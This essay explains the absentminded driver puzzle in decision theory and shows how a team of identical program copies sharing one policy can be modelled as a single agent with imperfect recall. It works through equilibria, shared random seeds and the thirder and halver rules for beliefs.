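# Teams of identical copies as one agent with imperfect recall

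## The absentminded driver and the ideas needed to follow it

The absentminded driver is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. A driver must make the same choice at two points on a road and cannot tell which of the two he has reached. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) posed the puzzle in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* as one about a single person with a poor memory, but it also fits a group of identical copies of an agent that all run one policy and all gain or lose by the same result. A copy that does not know what the others have done is in much the same position as a driver who does not remember what he did, so game theorists can treat the group as a single forgetful agent.

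A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation the agent can recognise. Copies (or instances) are agents that run the same policy, called their shared policy. The driver's policy can be described by one number, so his case is small enough to work through by hand.

### The road home

Late at night, a man sits in a bar and plans his drive home. He has to take the highway and turn off at the second exit. Getting home is worth 4 to him. Turning off at the first exit leads him into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot go back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. These numbers are his payoffs, and he wants the highest average payoff.

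The two intersections look alike to the driver, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. (If two seem too few to lose count of, Piccione and Rubinstein suggest imagining the seventeenth intersection.) He knows while still in the bar that he will have this problem, but he cannot prevent it, because the puzzle rules out external aids such as tying a knot in his handkerchief as he passes the first exit.

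Game theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree. The tree starts at a point called the root. Each point where the agent must act is a decision node, with one branch for each available action. A complete run follows the branches from the root to an end point, which has a payoff. The driver's tree has two decision nodes, one for each intersection, and three end points, with payoffs 0, 4 and 1.

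The branches alone don't show what the driver knows, so game theorists group decision nodes into information sets, which are sets of nodes that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts. The driver's two intersections form one such set. He can have beliefs about which intersection he is at, but he cannot make his action depend on it. The plan "continue at the first, exit at the second" would bring him home every time, but he cannot carry it out because whatever he decides in the bar will apply at both intersections.

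### The best plan made in advance

If the driver doesn't randomize, he has two policies. He can always exit, which gives him 0, or always continue, which gives him 1. He should therefore plan to continue to the motel.

He does better by tossing a coin at each intersection. Half the time he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. A quarter of the time he continues once, then exits and gets 4, and a quarter of the time he continues twice and gets 1. His average payoff is 1.25.

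A fair coin is only one choice of odds. Let p be the probability that he continues whenever he comes to an intersection. He exits at once with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it. The curve therefore has a single peak at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. With this policy the driver lands in the disastrous area on one trip in three, gets home on two trips in nine and sleeps at the motel on four in nine. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, called such a policy planning-optimal because it is the best one when the agent chooses the whole policy in advance. It is also called the global optimum, meaning the highest point of the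 payoff curve over all permitted values of p.

The calculation assumes that the driver makes a fresh random draw at every intersection. If he instead tossed one coin in the bar and followed it for the whole trip, he would exit at the first intersection on some nights and continue past both on others, so his average payoff would lie between 0 and 1. Randomizing helps him only because it can make him act differently at two intersections that look the same to him.

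In most decision problems, randomizing offers no such gain. If an agent meets each information set at most once in any run, the probability it uses there enters the calculation for each run at most once. Its average payoff, plotted against that probability with everything else held fixed, is therefore a straight line. A straight line is never higher in the middle than at both ends, so the agent loses nothing by picking one action outright. The driver's p can enter twice in one run, which produces a p² term, and a curve with a p² term can peak in the middle.

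In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a version with a longer road, where the agent can meet the same information set three times. It gets 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff is 6p²(1 − p), which has a maximum of 8/9, again at p = 2/3. In general, the average payoff is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, with degree at most the largest number of decisions the agent can face in one run.

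### Forgetting, made exact

The driver has imperfect recall, meaning that at some decision point he lacks information he had at an earlier one. Piccione and Rubinstein define this using the agent's experience at a node, which is the ordered list of information sets it has met and actions it has taken on the way there. An agent has perfect recall if its experience is the same at any two nodes in the same information set. The driver's two intersections are in the same information set because he can't tell them apart. But his experience at the first is just "intersection", while at the second it is "intersection, continue, intersection", so he doesn't have perfect recall.

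Imperfect recall differs from imperfect information because it involves forgetting. A card player who cannot see her opponent's hand has an information set with one node for each hand the opponent might hold. She has imperfect information, but she never knew the hand, so she has not forgotten it and her recall may still be perfect.

An agent can also forget without being absentminded in the technical sense. Absentmindedness is the kind of imperfect recall in which one run passes through the same information set more than once, as it does for the driver, who cannot tell whether he has already made a choice. Tewolde and colleagues describe a footballer taking a penalty who picks left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. Her recall is imperfect, but she knows which of the two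 choices she is making, so she has two information sets and meets each once.

These definitions are older than the puzzle. Harold Kuhn, whose papers of 1950 and 1953 gave the theory of game trees its modern form, introduced perfect recall as the condition that the rules allow each player to "remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices" (quoted in Battigalli and Generoso's *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, 2021). Kuhn's trees could include players who forget, but not the driver, because his definition of a game required that no run meet the same information set twice, as Hillas and Kvasov recount in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*.

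J. R. Isbell dropped that requirement in 1957 and called the additional games "nonlinear". Isbell also proved the result about chance given above, that without absentmindedness some policy with no randomness is at least as good as any other. Steve Alpern studied the same class in 1988 under the name "repetitive games". Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the word "absentmindedness" and the example of the driver, and the example drew the attention of other theorists. Much of the argument was about what the driver should do once he is on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between that and the plan he made in the bar, while Aumann and colleagues saw none. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein noted that the example had never been the centre of their original paper.

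### Two copies with one setting

Isbell had already interpreted imperfect recall in a way that doesn't require bad memory. In his interpretation, which Piccione and Rubinstein report, the decision maker is an organisation with many agents who want the same thing, act on different occasions, and receive their instructions from headquarters beforehand. If those instructions have to be simple, or the agents can't talk to one another, an agent may lack information that a colleague had an hour earlier, and the organisation as a whole has "forgotten" it.

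Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* writes the puzzle as a few lines of code, with a single function, S, representing the driver's decision. The code calls S for the first intersection, and if S returns "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise the code calls S again, and the payoff is 4 if S returns "exit" this time and 1 if it doesn't. Each call has its own random input, which doesn't show which call it is, so whoever writes S can choose only the share of inputs on which it returns "exit". The best share is one third.

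The two calls in this code could run on separate machines. They could be two copies of a program, installed at two intersections, with a single setting p that the programmer fixes for both. The copies make separate random draws, so one may continue where the other exits, but both use the same p. The driver is under the same constraint, since he arrives at each intersection with the same policy and no memory of the other. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* makes the related point that the link between his two decisions comes from his imperfect memory alone.

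The tree does not distinguish between the two stories because an information set records which points the agent cannot tell apart, but not why. Battigalli and Generoso regard this as a defect of the standard tree, which mixes what the rules let a player learn with what the player manages to remember. It is convenient for studying copies, though, because the same tree can represent a man who forgets and two programs that never exchanged a message.

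In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to software that many people deploy at once. Their example is a system that recommends content on many phones, each of which must act alone for a day before it reports back. The designers want to learn what users like. If the shared policy contains no randomness, every phone shows the same content and the designers learn very little. They would rather each phone made its own random draw, for much the same reason that the driver tosses his coin.

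The phones, like the two programs on the highway, form a common-payoff team, a group of players who all receive the same payoff from every outcome. No member can gain at another's expense, so the only difficulty is coordination. Players' strategies are usually considered stable if they form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by a unilateral deviation (changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs).

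The driver can serve as an example here too, if one splits him in two. Itzhak Gilboa proposed this in 1997, in one of the responses to the puzzle. Call the two agents A and B, and let a fair coin decide which of them meets the first intersection. A continues with probability p and B with probability q. If A comes first, their common payoff averages 4p(1 − q) + pq, or 4p − 3pq. If B comes first it averages 4q − 3pq. Over both cases the average is

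2p + 2q − 3pq.

When p and q are equal, this is the driver's own formula, 4p − 3p². If B uses q = 2/3, the expression becomes 2p + 4/3 − 2p, which is 4/3 for every p, so A cannot gain by changing p. By symmetry, B cannot gain by changing q when A uses p = 2/3. The driver's best plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium between A and B.

Piccione and Rubinstein found it hard to believe that anybody would think of the driver as two selves, each taking the other's behaviour as given. This objection has some force for a single human driver, but less for two programs on two machines, which really are separate. One can still ask whether a program should take its twin's choice as given when both run the same code.

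They also pointed out that the two-agent game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always continues and the other always exits. With p = 1 and q = 0, the average payoff is 2, which is above 4/3, and either agent would lower it by switching alone. Two independent agents could agree on this arrangement beforehand, but two copies cannot, because it requires them to run different policies.

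## How a team of copies becomes one forgetful agent

Any team of copies with a common payoff can be redrawn as a decision tree for a single agent with imperfect recall. The copies' choices go one after another along the tree, and all decision nodes where the copies would see the same thing go into one information set. The procedure also works in reverse, and the simplest case of this is Gilboa's splitting of the driver into two agents. Both directions preserve a shared policy's expected payoff, but they don't always preserve whether separate agents, free to choose for themselves, would stick to that policy.

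### Two taxis on one tree

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) give an example with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. Each taxi picks a trip without knowing the other's choice. The team earns 2 if the taxis make different trips. If they make the same trip, one group gets no ride and the team earns 1.

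The taxis choose at the same moment, but a tree needs an order. Let Auto choose at the root and Mobile at the next level, which has one node for each of Auto's choices. Mobile doesn't see what Auto did, so Mobile's two nodes form one information set, and it makes no difference which taxi the tree puts first. So far this is an ordinary game with imperfect information. If Auto drives to work with probability a and Mobile with probability b, the average payoff is

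1 + a + b − 2ab.

Now suppose that both taxis run the same software and carry no serial number or other mark that the software could read. Nothing distinguishes Auto's node from Mobile's two, so all three belong in a single information set. Every run passes through that set twice, which makes the combined agent absentminded. Writing w for the shared probability of driving to work, the payoff becomes

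1 + 2w − 2w².

This is the same kind of curve as the driver's 4p − 3p². It peaks at w = 1/2, where the taxis toss fair coins and earn 1.5 on average.

With n copies and two actions, the tree has n levels and 2ⁿ − 1 decision nodes, all in one information set, and every run passes through the set n times. Tewolde and colleagues call this number the set's degree of absentmindedness. Let p be the shared probability of the first action, and let vₖ be the team's average payoff over all the ways in which exactly k copies can choose it. Write C(n, k) for the number of those ways. The shared policy earns the sum, over every k from 0 to n, of

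C(n, k) × vₖ × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. For the taxis, n = 2 and the three values of vₖ are 1, 2 and 1, which gives 1 + 2w − 2w² again.

More actions only add more variables. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots choose among actions a, b and c. They earn 1 if all of them choose a, slightly more (1 + ε) if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If the shared policy gives the three actions probabilities x, y and z, the payoff is

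x¹⁰ + 10(1 + ε)yz⁹.

The second term is at most about 0.39(1 + ε), because independent draws seldom produce exactly one b and nine c's. For small ε, the best shared policy is therefore to always choose a. Absentmindedness makes it possible for randomness to help, but randomness doesn't help the robots here, even though their degree of absentmindedness is ten.

### Copies that see different things

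Most software reacts to its surroundings, so a shared policy usually has a separate set of action probabilities for each observation. Each observation gets its own information set.

Suppose each taxi can tell whether it starts the day in the residential district or the business district. Let r be the probability that it drives to work if it starts in the residential district, and s the probability if it starts in the business district. The payoff now depends on the districts where the taxis are randomly placed.

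If a fair coin picks one district for both taxis to start in, they always see the same thing. The payoff is 1 + r − r² + s − s², which is at most 1.5, so the taxis gain nothing from knowing where they are.

If the copies always start in different districts, the payoff is 1 + r + s − 2rs, which has no squared terms because each run visits each information set once. Driving to work from the residential district and home from the business district earns 2 every time, because the district tells the copies apart as a serial number would.

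If a separate coin places each taxi, the payoff is 1 + (r + s) − (r + s)²/2. The maximum is again 1.5, and any policy with r + s = 1 reaches it. One such policy is r = 1 and s = 0, so the taxis don't need to randomize their choices, because the coins that place them already supply the randomness.

The polynomial's degree in the probabilities attached to an observation is at most the number of copies that can receive that observation in one run. The combined agent is absentminded only if two copies can receive the same observation in the same run.

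One can also start from a polynomial and build the tree. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, do this with 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. Each variable becomes an information set with two actions, left and right, and the variable's value is the probability of going left there. A fair coin at the root picks one of the polynomial's two terms. If it picks the first, the agent passes through set x twice and set y once, and scores 4 if it goes left every time. If it picks the second, the agent passes through x, y and z once each, and scores −6 if it goes left every time. All other runs score 0. The expected score is half of 4x²y minus half of 6xyz, which is the original polynomial.

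The same tree can describe three copies of a program. On half the days, two observe x and one observes y, and on the other half, all three observe different things. Any polynomial in the shared policy's action probabilities is therefore the payoff of some team of copies, which affects how hard it is to find the best shared policy.

### Partners at bridge

Treating a team as one forgetful player is an old idea, and bridge is the usual example. North and South win or lose together, so we can treat them as a single player who sees North's cards when North bids and has forgotten them by the time South bids. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) lists the reasons such a joint player forgets. For instance, one partner may hold private information, or one may make a move that the other cannot see, which means the joint player forgets its own action. *Simplifying imperfect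 recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) uses a smaller example in which Alice and Bob share a goal, each chooses a side of a coin, and the two count as one player.

The joint bridge player has imperfect recall but isn't absentminded. North knows that he is North, so none of his decision nodes can share an information set with one of South's. The two partners can also follow different strategies. Isbell's result therefore applies, so if the opponents' play is fixed, some plan with no randomness is at least as good as any other.

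The first taxi formula shows why. For any fixed b, the payoff 1 + a + b − 2ab is a straight line in a, so Auto loses nothing by settling on one trip, and neither does Mobile. If Auto always drives to work and Mobile always drives home, they earn 2. Merging their information sets rules out that plan and turns the straight lines into a curve with its peak in the middle, so the taxis, now absentminded, do best by choosing at random.

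McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) found a similar divide in a more general setting in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. With unlimited memory, only a deterministic policy can be the single best policy for a task, but among memoryless policies, one that randomizes can be the single best.

Results about ordinary teams therefore don't automatically carry over to copies. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for example, assumes that players always know how many actions have come before theirs. This rules out absentmindedness, since a player who can count the moves can tell apart any two nodes on the same path. An odometer would give the driver this ability. Two taxis that choose at the same moment would need something that differs between them, and a clock would not help because only the game tree puts one choice before the other.

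### Splitting the driver

Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that one can and should set up decision problems so that no path meets the same information set twice, which rules out absentminded trees. The driver then becomes the two agents A and B, and a fair coin decides their order. If they continue with probabilities a and b, their common payoff is 2(a + b) − 3ab.

Gilboa's game can also be treated as a team game with simultaneous moves, even though the driver reaches his intersections one after the other. Both agents write down "continue" or "exit" before the trip, and the second agent's note is ignored if the first one exits. The team earns 1 if both write "continue" and 0 if both write "exit". If their notes differ, the team earns 4 when the agent who continues comes first and 0 when the agent who exits comes first, for an average of 2. The payoffs for zero,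 one and two agents continuing are therefore 0, 2 and 1, and the formula for n copies gives 4p(1 − p) + p², which is also the driver's payoff.

The equilibrium depends on the random order. Suppose instead that agent A always takes the first intersection and agent B the second. The payoff is then 4a − 3ab. If a and b must be equal, this is still 4p − 3p², so the best shared policy is still 2/3. But it is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because with b at 2/3 the payoff is 2a, and A can raise it from 4/3 to 2 by always continuing. An agent that knows its position can choose a policy to suit it. When a coin decides the order, each agent has to average over both positions, and at 2/3 neither can gain by changing alone.

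The same method works for longer roads. The three-intersection road, where the driver earns 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, becomes a team of three agents in random order. If they continue with probabilities a, b and c, the payoff is

2(ab + ac + bc) − 6abc.

Setting a, b and c all equal to p gives 6p²(1 − p), the payoff of the original road. If b and c are both 2/3, the payoff does not depend on a, so the first agent cannot gain by deviating. More generally, if a run can visit an information set up to k times, we can replace the set with k agents and assign them to the visits in random order. No agent's probability then appears in the payoff with a power above one.

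In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) applied Gilboa's idea to games with any number of players. Kuhn had already split a player into one agent per information set. Lambert et al. split the player further wherever a single run of the game can return to the same set.

They show what this achieves with a game in which a policeman chases the driver. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the exits, and a camera always catches the driver at the second exit. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he loses 1; otherwise she gets 0. If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, her average payoff is p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q). For a fixed q this curve bends upwards, so her best reply is always to continue for certain or exit for certain, but he would then wait where he would catch her. The game therefore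 has no Nash equilibrium if she changes her behaviour at both exits together. If each visit counts as a separate agent, there is an equilibrium with p at about 0.62 and q at about 0.45.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, use the link between forgetful agents and teams to extend a hardness result for imperfect-recall problems to teams of five interchangeable players. They write that "there does not appear to be a sharp distinction" between an absentminded agent, several copies of one agent, and symmetric agents who all play alike. This is right about the payoff of a shared policy, which is the same polynomial in all three cases. But the cases differ once the agents may choose separately. Gilboa's two agents have a second equilibrium, with no counterpart for a single driver, in which one always continues and the other always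 exits.

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, tested which equilibrium people play. They argued that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make a subject absentminded, so they had people play Gilboa's two-agent game. When they repeatedly re-paired subjects at random, they found strong support for the equilibrium that matches the driver's best plan. Re-pairing makes it difficult for two people to learn to divide the roles, as they might if they stayed together. The experiment is therefore good evidence about strangers who cannot agree on roles. Since none of the subjects were made absentminded, it provides no evidence about how a forgetful person chooses.

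### Which teams qualify

One can calculate the payoff of a shared policy in any team game. But as the example with the fixed order of A and B showed, the best shared policy need not be an equilibrium among separate players unless they are interchangeable. Emmons and colleagues define interchangeability precisely, using symmetries of the game. A symmetry is a reshuffling of the players such that, if they swap strategies accordingly, their payoffs are swapped in the same way. In a common-payoff team, the payoff stays the same.

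Symmetries sort players into groups called orbits. Two players are in the same group if some sequence of symmetries moves one into the other's position. A combination of strategies respects the symmetries if everyone in a group uses the same strategy. If all players form one group, a single policy serves the whole team. If there are several groups, such as taxis and delivery vans, each has its own policy, and the combined agent needs separate information sets for each.

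Two players in the same group cannot always swap places while the others stay put. For example, suppose four copies sit around a table and the payoff depends on what neighbours do. Everyone can move one seat to the left without changing the game, so all four are in one group. But if only two neighbours swap seats, some copies get new neighbours and the payoff can change.

A variant of the taxi game has no symmetry. Auto has a permit to enter only the workplace and Mobile only the residential area, so a taxi that attempts the other trip earns nothing. The payoff is 1 + a − b. The best plan is for Auto to always drive to work and Mobile to always drive home, which earns 2 in total. If they share one probability w and cannot see their permits, the payoff is 1 + w − w = 1 for every w.

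The taxis can recover the payoff of 2 if their software can read the permits. Suppose the programmer chooses the policy before anyone hands out the permits, and each taxi is equally likely to get either one. The programmer is then choosing a complete plan, with an instruction for each permit, for two interchangeable taxis. If both follow the plan "go where the permit allows", they earn 2.

Emmons and colleagues compare this with the veil of ignorance, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi that people should choose a society's rules before they know their place in it. Many more teams then qualify, because the town can be lopsided and the vehicles can differ as long as each copy is equally likely to end up in each situation. Emmons and colleagues expect this to be common when AI systems share source code or learned parameters. Some software, such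 as customer-service chatbots or the nodes of a computing cluster, may even start in identical conditions.

### Separate draws and shared draws

The driver's expected payoff of 4/3 depends on an independent random draw at each intersection. Two programs on two machines may not draw independently, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, called a seed. If both machines start from the same seed and have made the same number of draws, they get the same number and make the same choice.

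If the two programs share a random seed, they act like the driver who tosses a single coin in the bar. They never get home, and their average payoff is p, the probability of continuing, so they do best by always continuing, which earns 1. The shared seed therefore removes the whole benefit of randomizing, even though each program, looked at alone, behaves exactly as before.

Even a partial link between the draws is costly. Suppose the two draws coincide with probability c and are otherwise independent. The payoff is then

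cp + (1 − c)(4p − 3p²).

When c is 1/2, the best p rises to 5/6 and the payoff falls to about 1.04. Once c reaches 2/3, the drivers do best by always continuing.

In game theory, a player with a mixed strategy draws once at random before the game to pick a complete deterministic plan, while a player with a behavioural strategy draws afresh at every decision. Kuhn showed in 1953 that the two kinds of strategy are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. The equivalence does not hold in general with imperfect recall, and copies that share a random seed have a mixed strategy when they may need a behavioural one.

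When a team of copies has no opponent, randomizing with a shared seed never gives a higher expected payoff than the best deterministic shared policy. Each value of the seed gives all the copies the same deterministic policy, so the expected payoff is an average over such policies and cannot exceed the payoff of the best one.

A shared random draw helps players who have to match but have no shared names for their options. In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, two players each pick a colour. They earn 12 if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 if they match on red, and nothing if they differ. If nothing singles out one of the three better colours, each player has to treat them alike. Picking among the three at random earns 4 on average, so the players do best to pick red. With a shared random draw, they could both pick the same one of the three and earn 12. Two copies of a program that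 use the same names for the colours don't need the draw, because their programmer can write "yellow" into the program.

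## What a copy should believe and do when it acts

In the bar, the driver calculates that he should continue with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that once he is on the road, he can find a reason to abandon this plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. A program that re-evaluates its instructions whenever it has to act can do the same. Whether it does depends on the probability it assigns to each position and on which other choices it expects to change along with its own.

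### How the driver changes his mind

Piccione and Rubinstein first consider a driver who cannot randomize. He has planned to continue at every intersection and sleep at the motel, for a payoff of 1. Under this plan every trip passes both intersections, so when he reaches one, he gives each a probability of one half. Exiting would give him 4 if this is the second exit and 0 if it is the first. The average is 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing, so he wants to exit. But if this reasoning is good now, it was just as good at any earlier intersection, and he would have left the highway there. He must therefore be at the first exit, where he should continue. That returns him to his original plan, and the same argument for exiting applies again.

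Randomizing doesn't remove the problem. In nine typical trips under the plan p = 2/3, three end at the first exit, two at home and four at the motel. All nine trips reach the first intersection and six reach the second, which makes fifteen arrivals. A driver who finds himself at an intersection therefore believes with probability 9/15, or 3/5, that it is the first.

Suppose he holds on to that belief and considers a new p, to use here and at any later intersection. If he is at the first, the new p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 4 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p, or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

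(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

This peaks at 1.8 when p = 1/3, while staying with 2/3 gives 1.6. He now wants to exit more often because he may already be at the exit that leads home.

However, the belief of 3/5 came from the old plan. A driver who always continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second intersection on one trip in three, so he should believe with probability 3/4 that he is at the first, and he then prefers p = 1/2. Once he expects to use 1/2, he prefers 5/12. In general, a driver who expects to use q prefers 2/3 − q/2, and the revisions settle at 4/9, where the preferred and expected probabilities are equal. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent policy, because a driver who reasons this way would revise any other. Judged from the bar, it is worth 32/27, about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

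The switch to 1/3 does even worse. Whatever makes the driver choose 1/3 at one intersection makes him choose it at the other too, so he makes the whole trip at 1/3 and averages 1, not 1.8. The 1.8 figure would be right for a mechanic who picks one of the fifteen arrivals at random, resets the driver's p from that point on, and never does so again. When the mechanic picks an arrival at the second intersection, the driver has got there under the old policy and can get home under the new one. The driver can't use the old policy at the first intersection and the new one at the second, because he would have switched at the first as well.

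### What the driver controls

Most of the replies to Piccione and Rubinstein recover p = 2/3 by changing what the driver controls when he reconsiders.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry require that the driver control only what he does at his current intersection, and that any reasoning that holds at one intersection also hold at the other. So he takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given and looks for a policy he would have no reason to depart from at either.

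Let p be his policy. His probability of being at the first intersection is 1/(1 + p). If he continues there, he can expect 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, from the rest of the trip, and if he continues at the second he gets 1. Exiting gives him 0 at the first and 4 at the second. Weighted by his beliefs, continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) and exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p), so the gain from continuing is

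(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

The gain is positive when p is below 2/3, so he would rather continue for certain, and negative when p is above 2/3, so he would rather exit for certain. At p = 2/3 both actions are worth 8/5, so the gain is zero and he has no reason to change his policy. Aumann and colleagues call a policy that passes this test action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein had already reached the same result near the end of their original paper, using what they call the "modified multiself" approach, and they proved that the best plan always passes. The numerator of the gain, 4 − 6p, is also the slope of the payoff curve that the driver drew in the bar, which is an instance of a general theorem relating these choices to gradients.

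In the draft paper *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) is unhappy with this solution. The driver is indifferent at 2/3, so he has no particular reason to use those odds, and Schwarz asks how he can then be certain that he uses them at the other intersection. The same difficulty comes up wherever game theorists ask players to randomize. It is easier to resolve for a program than for a person, because the program can read the probability in its own code. The test only requires that the program have no reason to change that probability from 2/3.

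Schwarz also mistakenly claims that the two requirements have no solution if there is a second motel, worth 1, at the first exit. The gain from continuing becomes (3 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is zero at p = 1/2, and the expected payoff calculated at the bar, 1 + 3p − 3p², also peaks at p = 1/2.

The case is harder if the driver has no coin. His best plan is then to continue always, but at p = 1 the gain from continuing is −1, so exiting looks better. If he plans always to exit, the gain from continuing is 4. So neither policy open to him is action-optimal, even the best one. Schwarz reports that Aumann and colleagues set this case aside as uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein, in their response to the critics, say that it shows the paradox in full strength. Copies that draw from the same random seed are in this position, since they always act alike. Each would do well to exit while the other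 continued, but they can't arrange it, so every policy they can follow fails a test based on such departures.

Gilboa's game has no planning stage, and each of its two agents controls only its own choice. When both continue with probability p, agent A's payoff rises at the rate 2 − 3p as A continues more often. This rate is Aumann and colleagues' gain, (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), multiplied by (1 + p)/2, the probability that A gets to act. The two replies therefore make the same calculation, as Barton Lipman pointed out at the time. Piccione and Rubinstein object that treating the driver as separate agents rules out, by definition, a driver who controls what he does at the next intersection, for example by keeping a resolution for ten minutes.

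*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) gives the agent a little more control. The agent can change its present action and its actions at information sets that the original plan would never reach. The main example involves forgetting without absentmindedness. A player can stop at once and take 3, or play a game of chance. If she plays, she receives 2 and sees a random move, l or r. She can then leave with the 2 or continue to a last choice between Left and Right, but by then she has forgotten the random move. Left brings her total to 5 after l, and Right brings it to 6 after r. If she chooses wrong, she loses the 2.

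Her best plan is to play, leave after l, go on after r, and then choose Right, for an average of 4. By Piccione and Rubinstein's standard the plan is inconsistent, because after l she would rather go on and choose Left. Battigalli questions whether she could bring this about, since at the last choice she will have noticed no departure from her plan, so she will assume that the random move was r and choose Right. The problem is easier to see with two people, one who watches the random move and a partner who makes the last choice. If the watcher goes on after l, the partner takes that as a sign of r.

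Piccione and Rubinstein reply with a battlefield example. An officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe its position to the gunners but still able to order them to fire, so someone who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on instructions. But the gunners observe the order, so a tree for that battle needs a separate information set for each order they might receive. That makes it a different problem from Battigalli's.

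Battigalli's standard also accepts worse plans. Suppose the watcher goes on after l and leaves after r, and the partner always chooses Left. They average 3.5, and neither can do better alone, but they could average 4 if both changed.

Joseph Halpern's reply, as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, lets the driver replan only on his first arrival at an information set. A driver who is replanning therefore knows he is at the first intersection, faces the same curve as in the bar, and again chooses 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this restriction hard to make sense of. The driver may be inferring from his wish to change the plan that this is his first chance to do so, but then he should also learn something from having no such wish. An engineer could make Halpern's assumption true with a lock that lets the shared policy change only before any copy has acted, though this amounts to planning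 in advance.

Piccione and Rubinstein think the tree doesn't determine what the driver controls. They see some appeal both in assuming that he controls only his present action and in assuming that he also controls later ones, but they think neither assumption is always valid. Aumann and colleagues had said that only a mysterious psychic process could let him control what he does at the other intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious process persuades him that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do when he faces the identical situation again.

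They add a variant in which the driver consults a program at each intersection. The program computes the rational policy, and he can type Y to carry it out or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability. If the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection, typing N can look better. With copies, Aumann and colleagues' calculation applies if N rewrites only the copy at hand, and Piccione and Rubinstein's applies if it rewrites that copy and every later one. If both copies see the same screen and run the same reasoning, either both will type N or neither will.

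### Two rules for where one is

The probability of 3/5 came from counting arrivals. One can count trips instead, and the two counts lead to two rules for beliefs.

Thirding uses the visit frequency F, the expected number of times a run enters the information set. It is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each node in the set. The probability of being at a particular node h is

P(h) / F.

Halving uses R, the probability that a run enters the set at all. For a run z that does so, the probability of being in that run is

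P(z) / R,

however many times the run enters the set. To get a probability for the agent's position within the run, Piccione and Rubinstein divide the run's probability equally among its visits.

For the driver, F is 1 + p, so thirding puts him at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + p). R is 1, because every trip reaches an intersection, so under halving each destination keeps the probability it had in the bar. Halving then splits the probability of trips that reach both intersections equally between the two, which puts him at the first with probability 1 − p/2. At p = 2/3, halving gives 2/3 and thirding gives 3/5. Without absentmindedness, no run enters an information set twice, so F equals R and the two rules agree.

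The names "thirder" and "halver" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put a volunteer to sleep. They wake her once if the coin lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory between wakings. A thirder says that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since one waking in three follows heads. A halver says 1/2, since she already knew that she would wake. Piccione and Rubinstein use a tree of this shape to compare the two rules. They take no firm view on which is right, and they note that the driver's paradox arises under both.

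For copies, thirding follows from Bayes' rule if each has an identity of its own and a random seat. Take agent A in Gilboa's game, with an even chance of either seat. At the first intersection it certainly acts. At the second it acts only if the other copy continued, which has probability p. Given that A is acting, the probability that it is at the first is

(1/2) / (1/2 + p/2) = 1/(1 + p).

The same works for k copies seated at random among k possible visits. Each seat has probability 1/k, this factor cancels, and P(h)/F remains.

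Halving also follows from Bayes' rule, but with different evidence. Suppose a copy takes into account only that some copy is acting in this run. In the driver's problem that is certain from the start, so no trip becomes more or less likely. The two rules therefore differ over whether a copy has learned "I am acting" or only "one of us is acting". Copies with serial numbers that they can't read still have separate identities, which favours the first description. That description is harder to justify for the driver, because it is less clear that one man at two moments of an evening was assigned to either one at random.

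The rules often give the same beliefs. The two taxis, for example, both choose on every run, so every run has the same number of visits. The beliefs differ only when an action or an accident changes how many copies get to act.

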